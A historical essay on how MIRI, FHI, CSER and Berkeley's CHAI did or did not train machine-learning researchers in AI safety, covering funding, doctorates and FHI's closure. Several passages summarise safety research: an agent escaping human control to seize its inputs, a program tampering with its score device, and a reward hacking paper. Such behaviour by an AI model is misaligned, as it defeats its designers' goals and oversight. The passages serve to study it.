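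FHI did not take complete beginners as interns, and it increasingly left basic training to universities. In 2018 it advertised for interns to work on a specific project in a paid post lasting at least two and a half months. It asked for a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field, and described research experience as desirable but not essential. In a later version of the advertisement, FHI asked for research experience and said a successful applicant would typically be in graduate school for computer science.

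### Evans, Leike and Taylor

Evans, who ran the internships, had learned ML while studying philosophy. *Curriculum Vitae* (Evans, 2020) lists a doctorate in philosophy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), completed in 2015 under Roger White, a philosopher of science, and Vikash Mansinghka, who worked on machine learning. FHI employed Evans as a postdoctoral researcher that year and as a research scientist from 2017.

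Evans's education suggests that FHI's place in a philosophy faculty did not rule out ML training. One of the Faculty's own doctoral students could have learned ML much as he did by finding a second supervisor such as Michael Osborne, without FHI having to appoint a professor of ML. The thesis would still have had to satisfy philosophers, and few philosophy students have the mathematics and programming for such a project.

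FHI gave Evans several years to work on safety, and money for interns. He used some of that time to write *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* with Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Daniel Filan, another FHI intern. It is a free online textbook on writing programs that plan and that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, he began it in spring 2016. Anyone could learn from it without a place at Oxford, but readers could not get feedback from it on their own experiments.

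Leike needed less from FHI because his doctorate with Marcus Hutter had already taught him the theory of reinforcement learning. In November 2016 he published a way to measure how thoroughly an agent has explored the environments it might be in. By January 2017, when Evans listed him as a collaborator in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* (2017), Leike was at DeepMind but remained a research associate of FHI.

 

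Ough mentions Leike's time at FHI and then his part in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he did at DeepMind rather than FHI. Companies now use the method to train large language models. FHI gave Leike a first job after his doctorate and regular contact with DeepMind's researchers. He stayed in touch with FHI, which reported at the end of 2017 that he and Evans had presented at a workshop on aligned AI. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

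Jessica Taylor earned a master's degree in computer science at Stanford before she joined MIRI in 2015. MIRI put her in charge of its ML agenda the following year, a responsibility that a university would rarely give to someone without a doctorate. It also let her move between that agenda, logical induction and reflective oracles. But she had no senior ML researcher nearby who could suggest a smaller problem when the first one proved too hard. She left MIRI in 2017.

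Evans, Leike and Taylor had all learned ML at universities before either institute employed them. Their careers are also among the easiest to follow, because they kept publishing. Many people who left FHI after one contract are harder to trace, and some may have gained less from their time there.

### Administration and the closure of FHI

FHI's connection with Oxford created extra administrative work for its staff. In his account of FHI's final years, Sandberg recalls that staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work. FHI's administrators jokingly turned the number into a unit of effort called "the Oxford".

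The conflict became much more serious in 2020, when FHI had to stop hiring and raising funds. Sandberg says the Faculty of Philosophy imposed the freeze, while Ough says the university imposed the freeze on hiring. FHI lost lead researchers and many of its junior staff. Its AI governance programme left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Jan Kulveit, who led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, told Ough that he had to give up a planned expansion. A donor had offered the money, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers.

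Senior staff considered joining an Oxford college, leaving the university or moving to the physics department, but many of them valued the connection with Oxford and none of the plans succeeded. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, heard the news from a university IT worker who wanted Hammond's computer back.

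The Faculty has given no detailed public account of the closure. Chris Timpson, its chair from 2018, declined to speak to Ough. The university answered Ough's questions with a short statement that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close FHI. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He says that when he asked about a racist email he wrote in 1996, which became public in January 2023, the university told him it had nothing to do with the closure. The university had suspended him while it investigated the email, and cleared him in August 2023 of holding racist views.

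Some of the Faculty's complaints are known secondhand. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges. These complaints were minor, but FHI had also grown larger than the Faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

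Several people from FHI accept part of the blame. Sandberg writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and social contact to build a stable relationship with the Faculty, and that it several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, criticised Bostrom in his August 2021 resignation letter for putting his own research before relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, outlasted FHI in the same Faculty. This suggests that the Faculty could accept such an institute, although Ough notes that the Global Priorities Institute's work looked more like ordinary academic research.

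Most of these events came too late to explain why FHI trained so few ML researchers before 2018. A newcomer in 2016 would have faced slow paperwork and a short contract, but no hiring freeze. FHI's poor relations with its host began earlier, however. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI in 2014, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sharing a doctoral student with a computing or engineering department would have required goodwill and patience with forms. FHI's disputes were mainly with philosophers, so other departments may have been willing, but an institute that neglected its own host was unlikely to spend much time building relations with other departments.

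### MIRI's distance from universities

No faculty could freeze MIRI's hiring or close the institute, and MIRI outlived FHI. But this independence also left its researchers with fewer outside readers. MIRI was close to the Berkeley campus, according to Arbital, but its contact with ML researchers depended on invitations and events.

MIRI organised many of these. In May 2016 ten of its members flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop at FHI on controlling advanced AI. In May and June the two institutes also held a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, which more than fifty people from 25 institutions attended. Evans took part, and one workshop covered his subject, how to specify what people want. During those three weeks, a junior researcher at MIRI could meet almost everyone who worked on technical AI safety.

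Visitors who stay for a few days cannot follow a newcomer's progress, and no outsider had to read a MIRI researcher's work as examiners have to read a student's thesis. The nearest equivalent was Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, which came too late to improve the papers it covered.

The difference mattered most to researchers who might want to leave. A former FHI intern could show an ML professor a paper with experiments and an Oxford affiliation, while someone who had spent three years on MIRI's Agent Foundations work might have only technical reports that few ML researchers had read. Scott Garrabrant could fall back on his doctorate, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on his place at Berkeley. Researchers who had come to MIRI without a credential had no such fallback, although MIRI was the institute most willing to hire them.

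## What happened once professors, students and funding were brought together

### A new centre at Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to open the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Stuart Russell led the centre, and seven other professors joined him. Computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern came from Cornell University, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from the University of Michigan. Seven of the eight could supervise a doctorate in AI at their own universities.

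Open Philanthropy expected them to study how AI systems can learn what people value. One possible method was inverse reinforcement learning from text and video, which a machine learning student could start testing within months. Other topics were closer to philosophy, such as how to give a machine a goal that depends on vague terms like "health" or "death" and how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

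Open Philanthropy wanted to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and to give those already working on it more time for it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would firmly establish AI safety as part of machine learning. It had been studying how philanthropists helped create new academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new university centres.

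The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, less than MIRI had spent in 2015 and less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought the centre could use in its first year. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation. But CHAI could spend its money on students a university had selected, working under professors the university already paid.

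### CHAI's first doctorates

According to Russell's *Progress Report* (2020), CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students by September 2020. The first four people on its list of former students had all started their doctorates before the centre existed:

- Dorsa Sadigh belonged to another Berkeley professor's laboratory and came into contact with CHAI through a project with Dragan. She finished in 2017, about a year after the grant.
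- Jaime Fernández Fisac became interested in the subject during a course that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, a few months before the grant.
- Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already written *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with Russell, Dragan and Abbeel.
- Rohin Shah worked on programming languages for three years before he decided that AI safety was more important. He joined CHAI in autumn 2017 and changed subject without starting a new degree.

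Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) states that six students finished between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. One of them, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoctoral researcher (CHAI, 2021), so the correct number is five. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) adds four more between May 2022 and April 2023. Including the other former students on CHAI's *Our People* page brings the total to at least 16, provided that everyone listed with a final year completed the degree. Fourteen of the 16 took degrees in computing or engineering. Of the other two, Thomas Krendl Gilbert studied machine ethics and Vael Gates studied neuroscience.

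The table covers the 13 people whose starting and final years appear on the page.

| Student | Years | Went on to |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Stanford University |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Waymo, then Princeton University |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | DeepMind |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Cornell Tech |
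| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Cruise, a self-driving car company |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Stanford University |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | DeepMind |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | A postdoctoral post, then Meta |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR AI, a research nonprofit he founded |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit he directs |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | OpenAI |
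| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | OpenAI |

Of the three without dates, Scott Emmons went to Google DeepMind, Paria Rashidinejad stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher, and Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Four of the 16 became professors at leading American universities. In 2020 Russell wrote that Hadfield-Menell was, as far as CHAI knew, the first person a major university had hired after a job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI. CHAI depends on donors, so it has a reason to present its former students in the best light, but their jobs are easy to check.

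CHAI's students applied to Berkeley like everyone else. Several CHAI professors sat on the admissions committee of the university's AI laboratory, and the committee noticed that more and more applicants mentioned CHAI. Once admitted, students had an adviser, two weekly seminars, courses to take or help teach, and interns to look after. They considered the informal side of the centre even more important, especially help from other students and daily contact with the rest of the laboratory. FHI could also offer seminars and internships, but it did not have 20 other ML students for a newcomer to learn from.

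Berkeley already had the professors before CHAI was funded, so CHAI does not show what money can do without them. Hadfield-Menell had turned to AI safety there, in an ordinary computer science department, before the grant. The grant probably increased the number of such students, but so did other developments, including the growth of machine learning. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) received about 2,400 submissions in 2016 and about 9,500 in 2020, so a Berkeley laboratory would have had many more applicants even without CHAI.

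Funding for AI safety also grew. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts CHAI's total from Open Philanthropy at over $17.1 million by June 2022, more than three times the founding grant. One later gift, of $200,000 over two years, was specifically for research by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. By 2026 AI safety was an ordinary subject at Berkeley. BAIR (2026), the university's AI laboratory, listed safety alongside robotics and computer vision among the fields of that year's doctoral graduates.

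### How long a new programme takes

American universities usually close applications in December for the following autumn. Students who arrived at Berkeley in August 2016 had therefore applied long before CHAI opened. The first students who could choose Berkeley because of the centre arrived in autumn 2017. Two people in the table, Milli and Gleave, started that year. Milli finished in 2022 and Gleave in 2023.

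The 13 doctorates in the table took four to seven years, with an average of about five and a half. The true average is probably higher, because the table leaves out students who have not finished. Even a student who started because of CHAI and took only four years could not have finished before 2021. So although CHAI had money, professors and a famous university, no student from its own intake had completed a doctorate when 2018 began.

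The same calculation can be applied to the three institutes if one supposes that each had found a willing professor as soon as it was ready:

| | Ready | First student starts | Student finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Early 2013, when it turned to research | Autumn 2014 | About 2020, at Berkeley's average pace |
| FHI | 2011, with its first technical hire | October 2012 | 2015 or 2016 |
| CSER | September 2015, with its first researcher | October 2016 | 2019 or 2020 |

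Only FHI had time to supervise a doctorate from start to finish before 2018, so the lack of machine learning graduates from MIRI and CSER by then is almost no evidence about whether they could have trained any.

Counting students partway through a degree is a fairer test, because a student can enrol within a year or so. At the end of 2017, nine of the people in the table were doctoral students at Berkeley, though some had not yet joined CHAI. None of the three institutes had a comparable group of students working towards ML degrees on its subjects, and the length of a doctorate cannot explain that difference.

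### A theorem that moved from MIRI to Berkeley

MIRI researcher Andrew Critch, a mathematician with a Berkeley doctorate, took leave to help launch CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research at universities. He took an unfinished piece of work with him to CHAI. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, he became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018.

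Critch's result concerns two computer programs that can read each other's code and must each decide whether to cooperate. Each program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Cooperation is possible even though this looks circular, with each program's decision depending on the other's. If a short enough proof exists that both will cooperate, both programs will find it and cooperate, so the statement it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The theorem doesn't account for the length of proofs. Critch proved a version that does, and showed that both programs cooperate if they can search far enough.

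MIRI's researchers had conjectured the result but, according to Russell, found it hard to formalise rigorously enough for peer review. Critch worked out the formal version at MIRI and took it through peer review at CHAI. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

This is one of the few cases in which the institution changed but the author and the problem stayed the same. The paper is some evidence that a university post made it more worthwhile to finish work to a journal's standard. However, Critch already had a doctorate and might have published the result if he had stayed at MIRI. The subject was also still logic rather than ML, so a student with this theorem would have had a good chapter for a logic thesis.

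Critch's other project, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, also helped CHAI avoid some of the administrative trouble that FHI had at Oxford. For example, it employs Russell's assistant at CHAI, so the university does not have to create the post. This arrangement could give a university centre some of MIRI's freedom to hire.

### FHI's scholarships from 2018

From 2018, FHI funded doctoral students from almost every part of Oxford. Sandberg mentions law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Each student's department provided the place and the supervisor, while FHI provided money and colleagues and encouraged the students to contribute to its research. FHI therefore did not need a professor of machine learning in the Faculty of Philosophy, and its researchers did not have to promise to stay until a student finished.

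It is unclear how many of these students were in engineering or computer science. The wide range of subjects suggests that FHI did not mean the scholarships mainly as training in ML. The Research Scholars Programme does not seem to have been meant mainly as ML training either. Sandberg explains that when FHI advertised jobs, many applicants seemed too narrowly focused and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The programme gave its members two years to broaden their interests, whereas an ML doctorate requires a student to specialise.

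Michael Cohen is the clearest example of an Oxford student who combined ML with FHI's interests. According to CHAI, he took his doctorate under Michael Osborne, an ML academic in Engineering Science who had been in contact with FHI since 2011. Sandberg lists both men among the FHI staff whom the British Parliament invited to speak. It is uncertain whether an FHI scholarship paid for Cohen's degree, so his case is better evidence about supervision than about FHI's funding.

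Cohen studied when a very capable planning agent would escape human control to take over its own inputs, and designed idealised agents that would not. In 2020 he and Marcus Hutter presented one of these designs at COLT, the learning theory conference. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which it turns out worst. It can also let a human mentor act instead. If one of its models is correct and the agent is pessimistic enough, it will very probably avoid causing any kind of event that has never happened before. In the long run it does about as well as the mentor or better, and asks for help less and less often.

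This research is as abstract as much of what Hutter's students did in Canberra, and further from ordinary ML than Owain Evans's experiments at FHI, but Osborne was still able to supervise it. After his doctorate, Cohen became a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI under Russell.

FHI belonged to the same faculty in 2019 as in 2016, under the same rules about appointments and degrees, but it had far more money and had decided to spend some of it on students. Oxford's structure therefore did not prevent FHI from paying for an ML student in another department. Comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of money, however, because AI safety had also become more respectable in the meantime. A professor who would have hesitated over a thesis on the subject in 2013 could point to papers at the main conferences by 2018. Some of the scholars would also have found other funding and earned their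 doctorates without FHI.

### Cambridge after 2018

Adam Gleave took a master's degree in Cambridge's ML group, partly under Zoubin Ghahramani, before starting at Berkeley in 2017. His reasons for leaving may have had nothing to do with CSER. But someone who wanted a doctorate in AI safety could by then find a group of professors working on the subject at Berkeley but not at Cambridge.

In 2021, Cambridge's Department of Engineering appointed David Krueger as an assistant professor. Krueger had worked with FHI's researchers while studying ML in Montreal. He was affiliated with CSER, but the department employed him, and his doctoral students belonged to it. They worked on deep learning and AI safety.

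Russell's 2023 report lists one of Krueger's papers, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, among the work of CHAI's affiliates. Its first author was Joar Skalse, an Oxford researcher who had taken part in a discussion of AI safety at FHI in January 2018. Skalse, Krueger and two colleagues asked when it is safe to train a system on a proxy, a simplified stand-in for the reward its designers care about. For example, a household robot rewarded only for cleaning the kitchen can earn more reward by spending more time there and neglecting the bathroom, even if this leaves an owner who wants both rooms clean worse off.

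They called a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise its expected value while lowering that of the true reward. They proved that this condition is extremely strict. If the system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every behaviour. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2022. A few years earlier, a student at Oxford or Cambridge who wanted to work on this question would have struggled to find a supervisor who specialised in it.

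Krueger's appointment gave Cambridge the supervisor it had lacked, and CSER did not have to change its own staff or legal position. But by the time the engineering department hired him, a decade of deep learning had transformed its field, and safety researchers had a publication record that ML professors could judge. The department might well have rejected a similar candidate in 2015. The arrangement also depended on one person, and Krueger is now at the University of Montreal.

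In 2025, about ten years after hiring its first researchers, CSER launched its first degree programme, a master's in Global Risk and Resilience. The degree does not teach students to design and run ML experiments. CSER can now teach the subjects its own staff know, but to teach ML it would still need someone like Krueger.

### MIRI and the nonprofits that trained people

After 2017 MIRI had money and engineers, but it did not gain a professor, a doctoral programme or a steady flow of published ML research. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

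According to MIRI, its leaders became pessimistic that year about the whole field as well as their own research. Over the next two years they published essays and dialogues about the risks. In 2023, after ChatGPT had got the public talking about AI, MIRI shifted much of its effort to reaching a broad audience. It started a technical AI governance programme in 2024. The following year the programme's team drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI now describes its work as research and public outreach, and thinks AI development should stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem.

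MIRI's later history suggests that money and engineers are not enough to create a training programme in ML, but this is weak evidence because MIRI was not trying to build one. It kept much of its new research private, and its staff expected advanced AI too soon for slow investments to look attractive. In an autumn 2023 poll, to which most of its researchers responded, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. A student who began a doctorate the following autumn and progressed at Berkeley's average pace would have finished with about two and a half of those years left.

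MIRI did help people find places elsewhere. It ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, and CHAI's students and staff volunteered as contacts for attendees. It also helped set up a shared office for other organisations, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does ML experiments. MIRI often advised engineers who did not suit its own research to apply to Redwood.

Other independent nonprofits in Berkeley have since trained ML researchers without awarding degrees. Owain Evans, who ran FHI's internships, now leads a research group there. He also mentors newcomers through MATS and Astra, two fellowship programmes that offer funding and office space. Daniel Filan, a former FHI intern who became Russell's doctoral student, is a research manager at MATS. Redwood Research and Gleave's FAR AI publish experiments that ML researchers recognise as part of their field. Gleave, for example,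 worked with Russell and others at several institutions to train a program that beat a superhuman Go-playing system with a strategy that no human would fall for.

Like MIRI, these organisations are independent of universities, so independence cannot have ruled out ML training. Unlike MIRI in 2015, they have experienced ML researchers as mentors. Evans learned the subject at MIT, and Filan and Gleave at Berkeley. They also work in easier conditions than a nonprofit would have in 2015. More mentors are available, donors give far more to AI safety, and a newcomer can run a useful experiment on an existing language model within days. In 2015, students would have had to build and train most of their models themselves.

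## Whether the institutes were unable or unwilling

A simpler explanation is that MIRI, FHI and CSER were not trying to train ML researchers. MIRI defended its choice of work at length, in published plans, public question sessions and a recorded argument with its critics. FHI and CSER left much less evidence of what they intended. ML professors may also have been reluctant to help, whatever the institutes wanted.

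### MIRI's case for theory

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, arranged a meeting with MIRI because he kept criticising its strategy without knowing the reasons for it. He brought two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says that civilisation does not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI should "just go do it". Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, argues that MIRI has to start making technical progress because nobody else will.

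Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to artificial general intelligence was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But he expected a safe system to need a very different design from the start. He compared such a system to autopilot software, whose designers need guarantees about how it will behave.

MIRI explained how it chose problems in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay from its 2015 summer fundraiser. It gave the hypothetical example of someone who has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and wants to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write the program. With unlimited computing power, a program could learn to maximise a score by testing every possible model of what produces the score. But it could use only the models' predictions, and could not look inside the models for carbon atoms. If it found a way to tamper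 with the device that issues the score, it would probably do that instead of making diamond. To pursue diamond itself, it would need a model of the world in which it could identify diamond, even after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles.

MIRI looked for problems of this kind, which would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. It kept those that mathematicians could already make progress on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine. It modeled this approach on Claude Shannon's work in 1950, which explained how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, 46 years before Deep Blue. Four years of learning to train neural networks would have done little to prepare someone for such work.

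Steinhardt doubted at the 2013 meeting that mathematicians had the best skills for making AI safe. He thought statistical methods could be very robust and logical ones were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Three years later Open Philanthropy reported a similar intuition, that safety research was likely to be most effective "when closely coupled with cutting-edge machine learning research". The two opinions were hardly independent, since Karnofsky helped to make that grant decision and Steinhardt and Amodei were among the technical advisers.

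MIRI came to accept part of the objection. At its question session in October 2016, someone asked why an organisation that looked for neglected problems was moving into ML. Jessica Taylor replied that the problems on her ML agenda were neglected too, although others might have taken them up later. She also said she would find it hard to think about AI alignment without thinking about how to train learning systems with feedback (MIRI published the session). So neglect alone was not a reason to prefer theory to ML. But if MIRI was wrong to concentrate on theory in 2013, it made that mistake by choice, not because it was unable to do anything else.

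### What universities reward

MIRI also argued that universities gave researchers the wrong duties and incentives. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, said at the 2016 session that most academics had to take time away from research to supervise students, teach, write grant applications and sit on committees, and that few of these duties applied at MIRI. He added that MIRI's researchers did not need to publish many papers to keep their jobs.

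Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, gave another reason why MIRI's work rarely suited academic journals. MIRI deliberately chose questions that universities and companies were unlikely to study, and approached them from an unusual angle. In decision theory, for example, philosophers usually ask which choice seems reasonable to the person making it, whereas MIRI asked how to program a robot to choose reliably. Soares said he would think MIRI less important if he became convinced that academia and industry would do all the necessary kinds of research anyway.

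One of the main disputes in 2013 was whether academics could do this work. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the dispute that all five participants had approved. Karnofsky thought academics chiefly lacked the willingness to choose topics by how much good the research would do. If someone could get them to work on AI safety anyway, he expected many of them to be good at it. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description of a problem would be enough to start them off, because academics are trained to turn such descriptions into formal problems. Yudkowsky replied that he treasured people who could do this but would not rely on finding them. He thought MIRI had to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand it to anyone else.

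Later events partly support both sides. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his professors at Berkeley turned a concern that Bostrom had described in prose into a game between a human and a robot, without MIRI having half-solved the problem for them. But Jan Leike's doctoral thesis used reflective oracles, which MIRI had already defined and proved to exist, much as Yudkowsky had said it would have to. The Berkeley problem was close to existing ML, while reflective oracles came from logic. Yudkowsky may therefore have been right about the problems MIRI cared about most and too pessimistic about the rest.

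*Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014) reported that AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical research agenda was, and "What could my students and I do about it?" Their interest was a chance to get doctoral students working on AI safety. MIRI planned to respond by publishing an overview of its agenda, but where recruiting for itself conflicted with building a wider field, it would put recruiting first. It argued that the research was best done as a full-time career, and that only MIRI offered such jobs.

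MIRI was willing to teach, but its efforts were all meant to prepare people for its own research. Newcomers had struggled to contribute at its workshops, so it planned tutorials in many cities and kept funding MIRIx, a programme of workshops that other people organised. It also considered advertising in magazines for mathematicians and computer scientists.

When Soares took over MIRI in June 2015, he promised more engagement with mainstream academia. He listed the metrics MIRI used to judge itself, which included the numbers of papers at prestigious conferences, research associates and workshop attendees, but not of doctoral students.

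### The scarcest skill

MIRI did not regard ML experience, or supervision of any kind, as its most urgent need. When asked at the 2016 session, Soares said MIRI had considered hiring a senior mathematician to supervise its researchers but decided against it, because supervision did not seem to be "a key bottleneck on our research progress". He wanted people with the right intuitions for turning informal problems into mathematics, and had not found senior people more likely to have them.

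This is the clearest known case of an institute considering whether to appoint a supervisor and deciding against it. The supervisor would have guided staff in mathematics rather than students in ML, but an institute that saw little need for a supervisor in its own subject was unlikely to look for one in another field.

Soares's answer is open to doubt. Open Philanthropy's advisers had just concluded that supervision would have made a large difference to the output they reviewed. At the same session Soares named technical writing as one of MIRI's key bottlenecks, and MIRI repeated this in its fundraising appeal that autumn. Supervisors spend much of their time teaching students to write papers, so MIRI may have needed a supervisor more than Soares realised.

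Nate Soares described the shortage again in November 2018, writing that until recently MIRI had only known how to speed up its research by adding a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". This fits MIRI's hiring from 2013 to 2016 but not the ML agenda, which needed people who could run experiments and stalled when its few researchers turned to other projects.

### Fear of speeding up AI

MIRI's leaders worried about speeding up AI. This would have given them a reason not to train ML researchers if they thought better researchers would bring dangerous AI closer, but MIRI adopted a general policy based on the worry only in 2018.

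The earliest clear statement is Soares's reply in June 2015 to a commenter who asked whether MIRI's ideas might help others build unsafe AI. Soares thought a good theory of logical uncertainty was quite likely to make advanced AI arrive sooner. He accepted this because he would rather have ten years and systems built on solid theory than twenty years and systems built from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches bolted on at the end".

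MIRI accordingly published *Logical Induction* the following year. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, later recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result was not dangerous before releasing it.

In the 2018 post Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He wrote that its research might turn out like interval arithmetic, a method of calculating with upper and lower bounds that makes computations more trustworthy but no faster, or like probability theory, which helped researchers discover modern ML. MIRI could safely publish results of the first kind, but nobody could tell in advance which kind a new idea would be. Soares also reported that researchers held back from promising ideas when they expected to share them, and thought more freely in private.

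He admitted that secrecy would make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. Between 2013 and 2016, then, MIRI knew of the danger and published anyway. Its worry was also about its own theoretical discoveries, and teaching a few students methods that thousands of people already used would have sped up AI very little.

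### What FHI and CSER set out to do

FHI saw its job as starting new subjects. According to Sandberg, it would look for a neglected question, show that it mattered, invent the concepts needed to study it, "and then (hopefully) hand it off to others as the topic matures". On this view, FHI would show that AI safety was a real subject, and university departments would train the specialists.

FHI did pass some of its work on to others. Its research on insurers' catastrophe models went to a collaboration with another Oxford institute, and neuroscientists and microscope engineers took up parts of its 2008 plan for simulating a brain on a computer. Sandberg collected the goals that FHI published on its website between 2005 and 2020. They include understanding humanity's long-term prospects, thinking carefully about big questions and ensuring a flourishing future, but not training people.

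AI safety fits this pattern less well. Few departments were ready to take it on in 2013, and FHI kept working on it after more became interested. It hired Owain Evans and Jan Leike in 2015 and 2016 and took on interns. Sandberg also counts establishing organisations and helping to direct money to them as part of building a field, which is close to paying for students. FHI's general approach explains why it never planned a teaching programme in ML, but not why it waited until 2018 to support students in other departments. FHI's scattered projects may also have looked more like a plan to Sandberg in hindsight than they did at the time.

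On its early website, CSER described its goal as steering a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation towards securing humanity's long-term future. That suggests CSER meant to win over academics already at Cambridge, as it did when it recruited senior figures from economics and conservation biology to lead its projects. It does not seem to have said publicly whether it wanted to train ML researchers. In June 2014 MIRI was still writing about what CSER might do if it hired any researchers.

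### How willing ML professors were

To place a student in an ML group, an institute needed a professor who would accept the topic. At the 2016 session Soares said that several AI researchers, some quite prominent, had told him they had largely agreed with concerns about AI safety for some time but had felt uncomfortable saying so until very recently. He thought the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico had helped. He also thought *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christopher Olah, Steinhardt and others, might mark the turning point. He did not name the researchers, and MIRI had some interest in believing it had silent supporters.

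Sandberg also remembers people working in AI openly doubting that there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's researchers responded by regularly attending and publishing at AI conferences, partly to gain credibility, though he says they were also genuinely interested. Stuart Armstrong's paper with Laurent Orseau shows how publishing could win credibility, because specialists could check a theorem about Q-learning whatever they thought of superintelligence.

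Even in these years, some professors supervised students on safety, including Marcus Hutter in Canberra and Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley. Steinhardt worked on the reliability of ML systems at Stanford under Percy Liang and helped write *Concrete Problems* before he finished his doctorate. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Liang and Adrian Weller, a researcher in Cambridge's ML group, each received a grant.

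From the middle of 2015 an institute could have found possible partners by reading the list of grants, although applying for money did not commit a professor to taking a student, and many of the projects dealt with ordinary reliability rather than the dangers of superintelligence. Before then it would have had to rely on personal contacts. FHI had some excellent ones. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke at its conference in January 2011, and Russell gave the keynote lecture at another in Oxford in September 2013.

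No professor at Oxford, Cambridge or Berkeley is known to have refused a student proposed by one of the institutes in these years. Refusals are seldom made public, so little can be inferred from this about how many professors would have agreed. Still, the argument that professors were reluctant rests on what people in the field said, not on failed attempts to place a student.

### The dispute over MIRI's manner

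Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had made the reluctance worse. In 2016 it wrote that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or unwilling to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It added that unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff had sometimes carried similar risks. It published no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how common or serious these episodes were.

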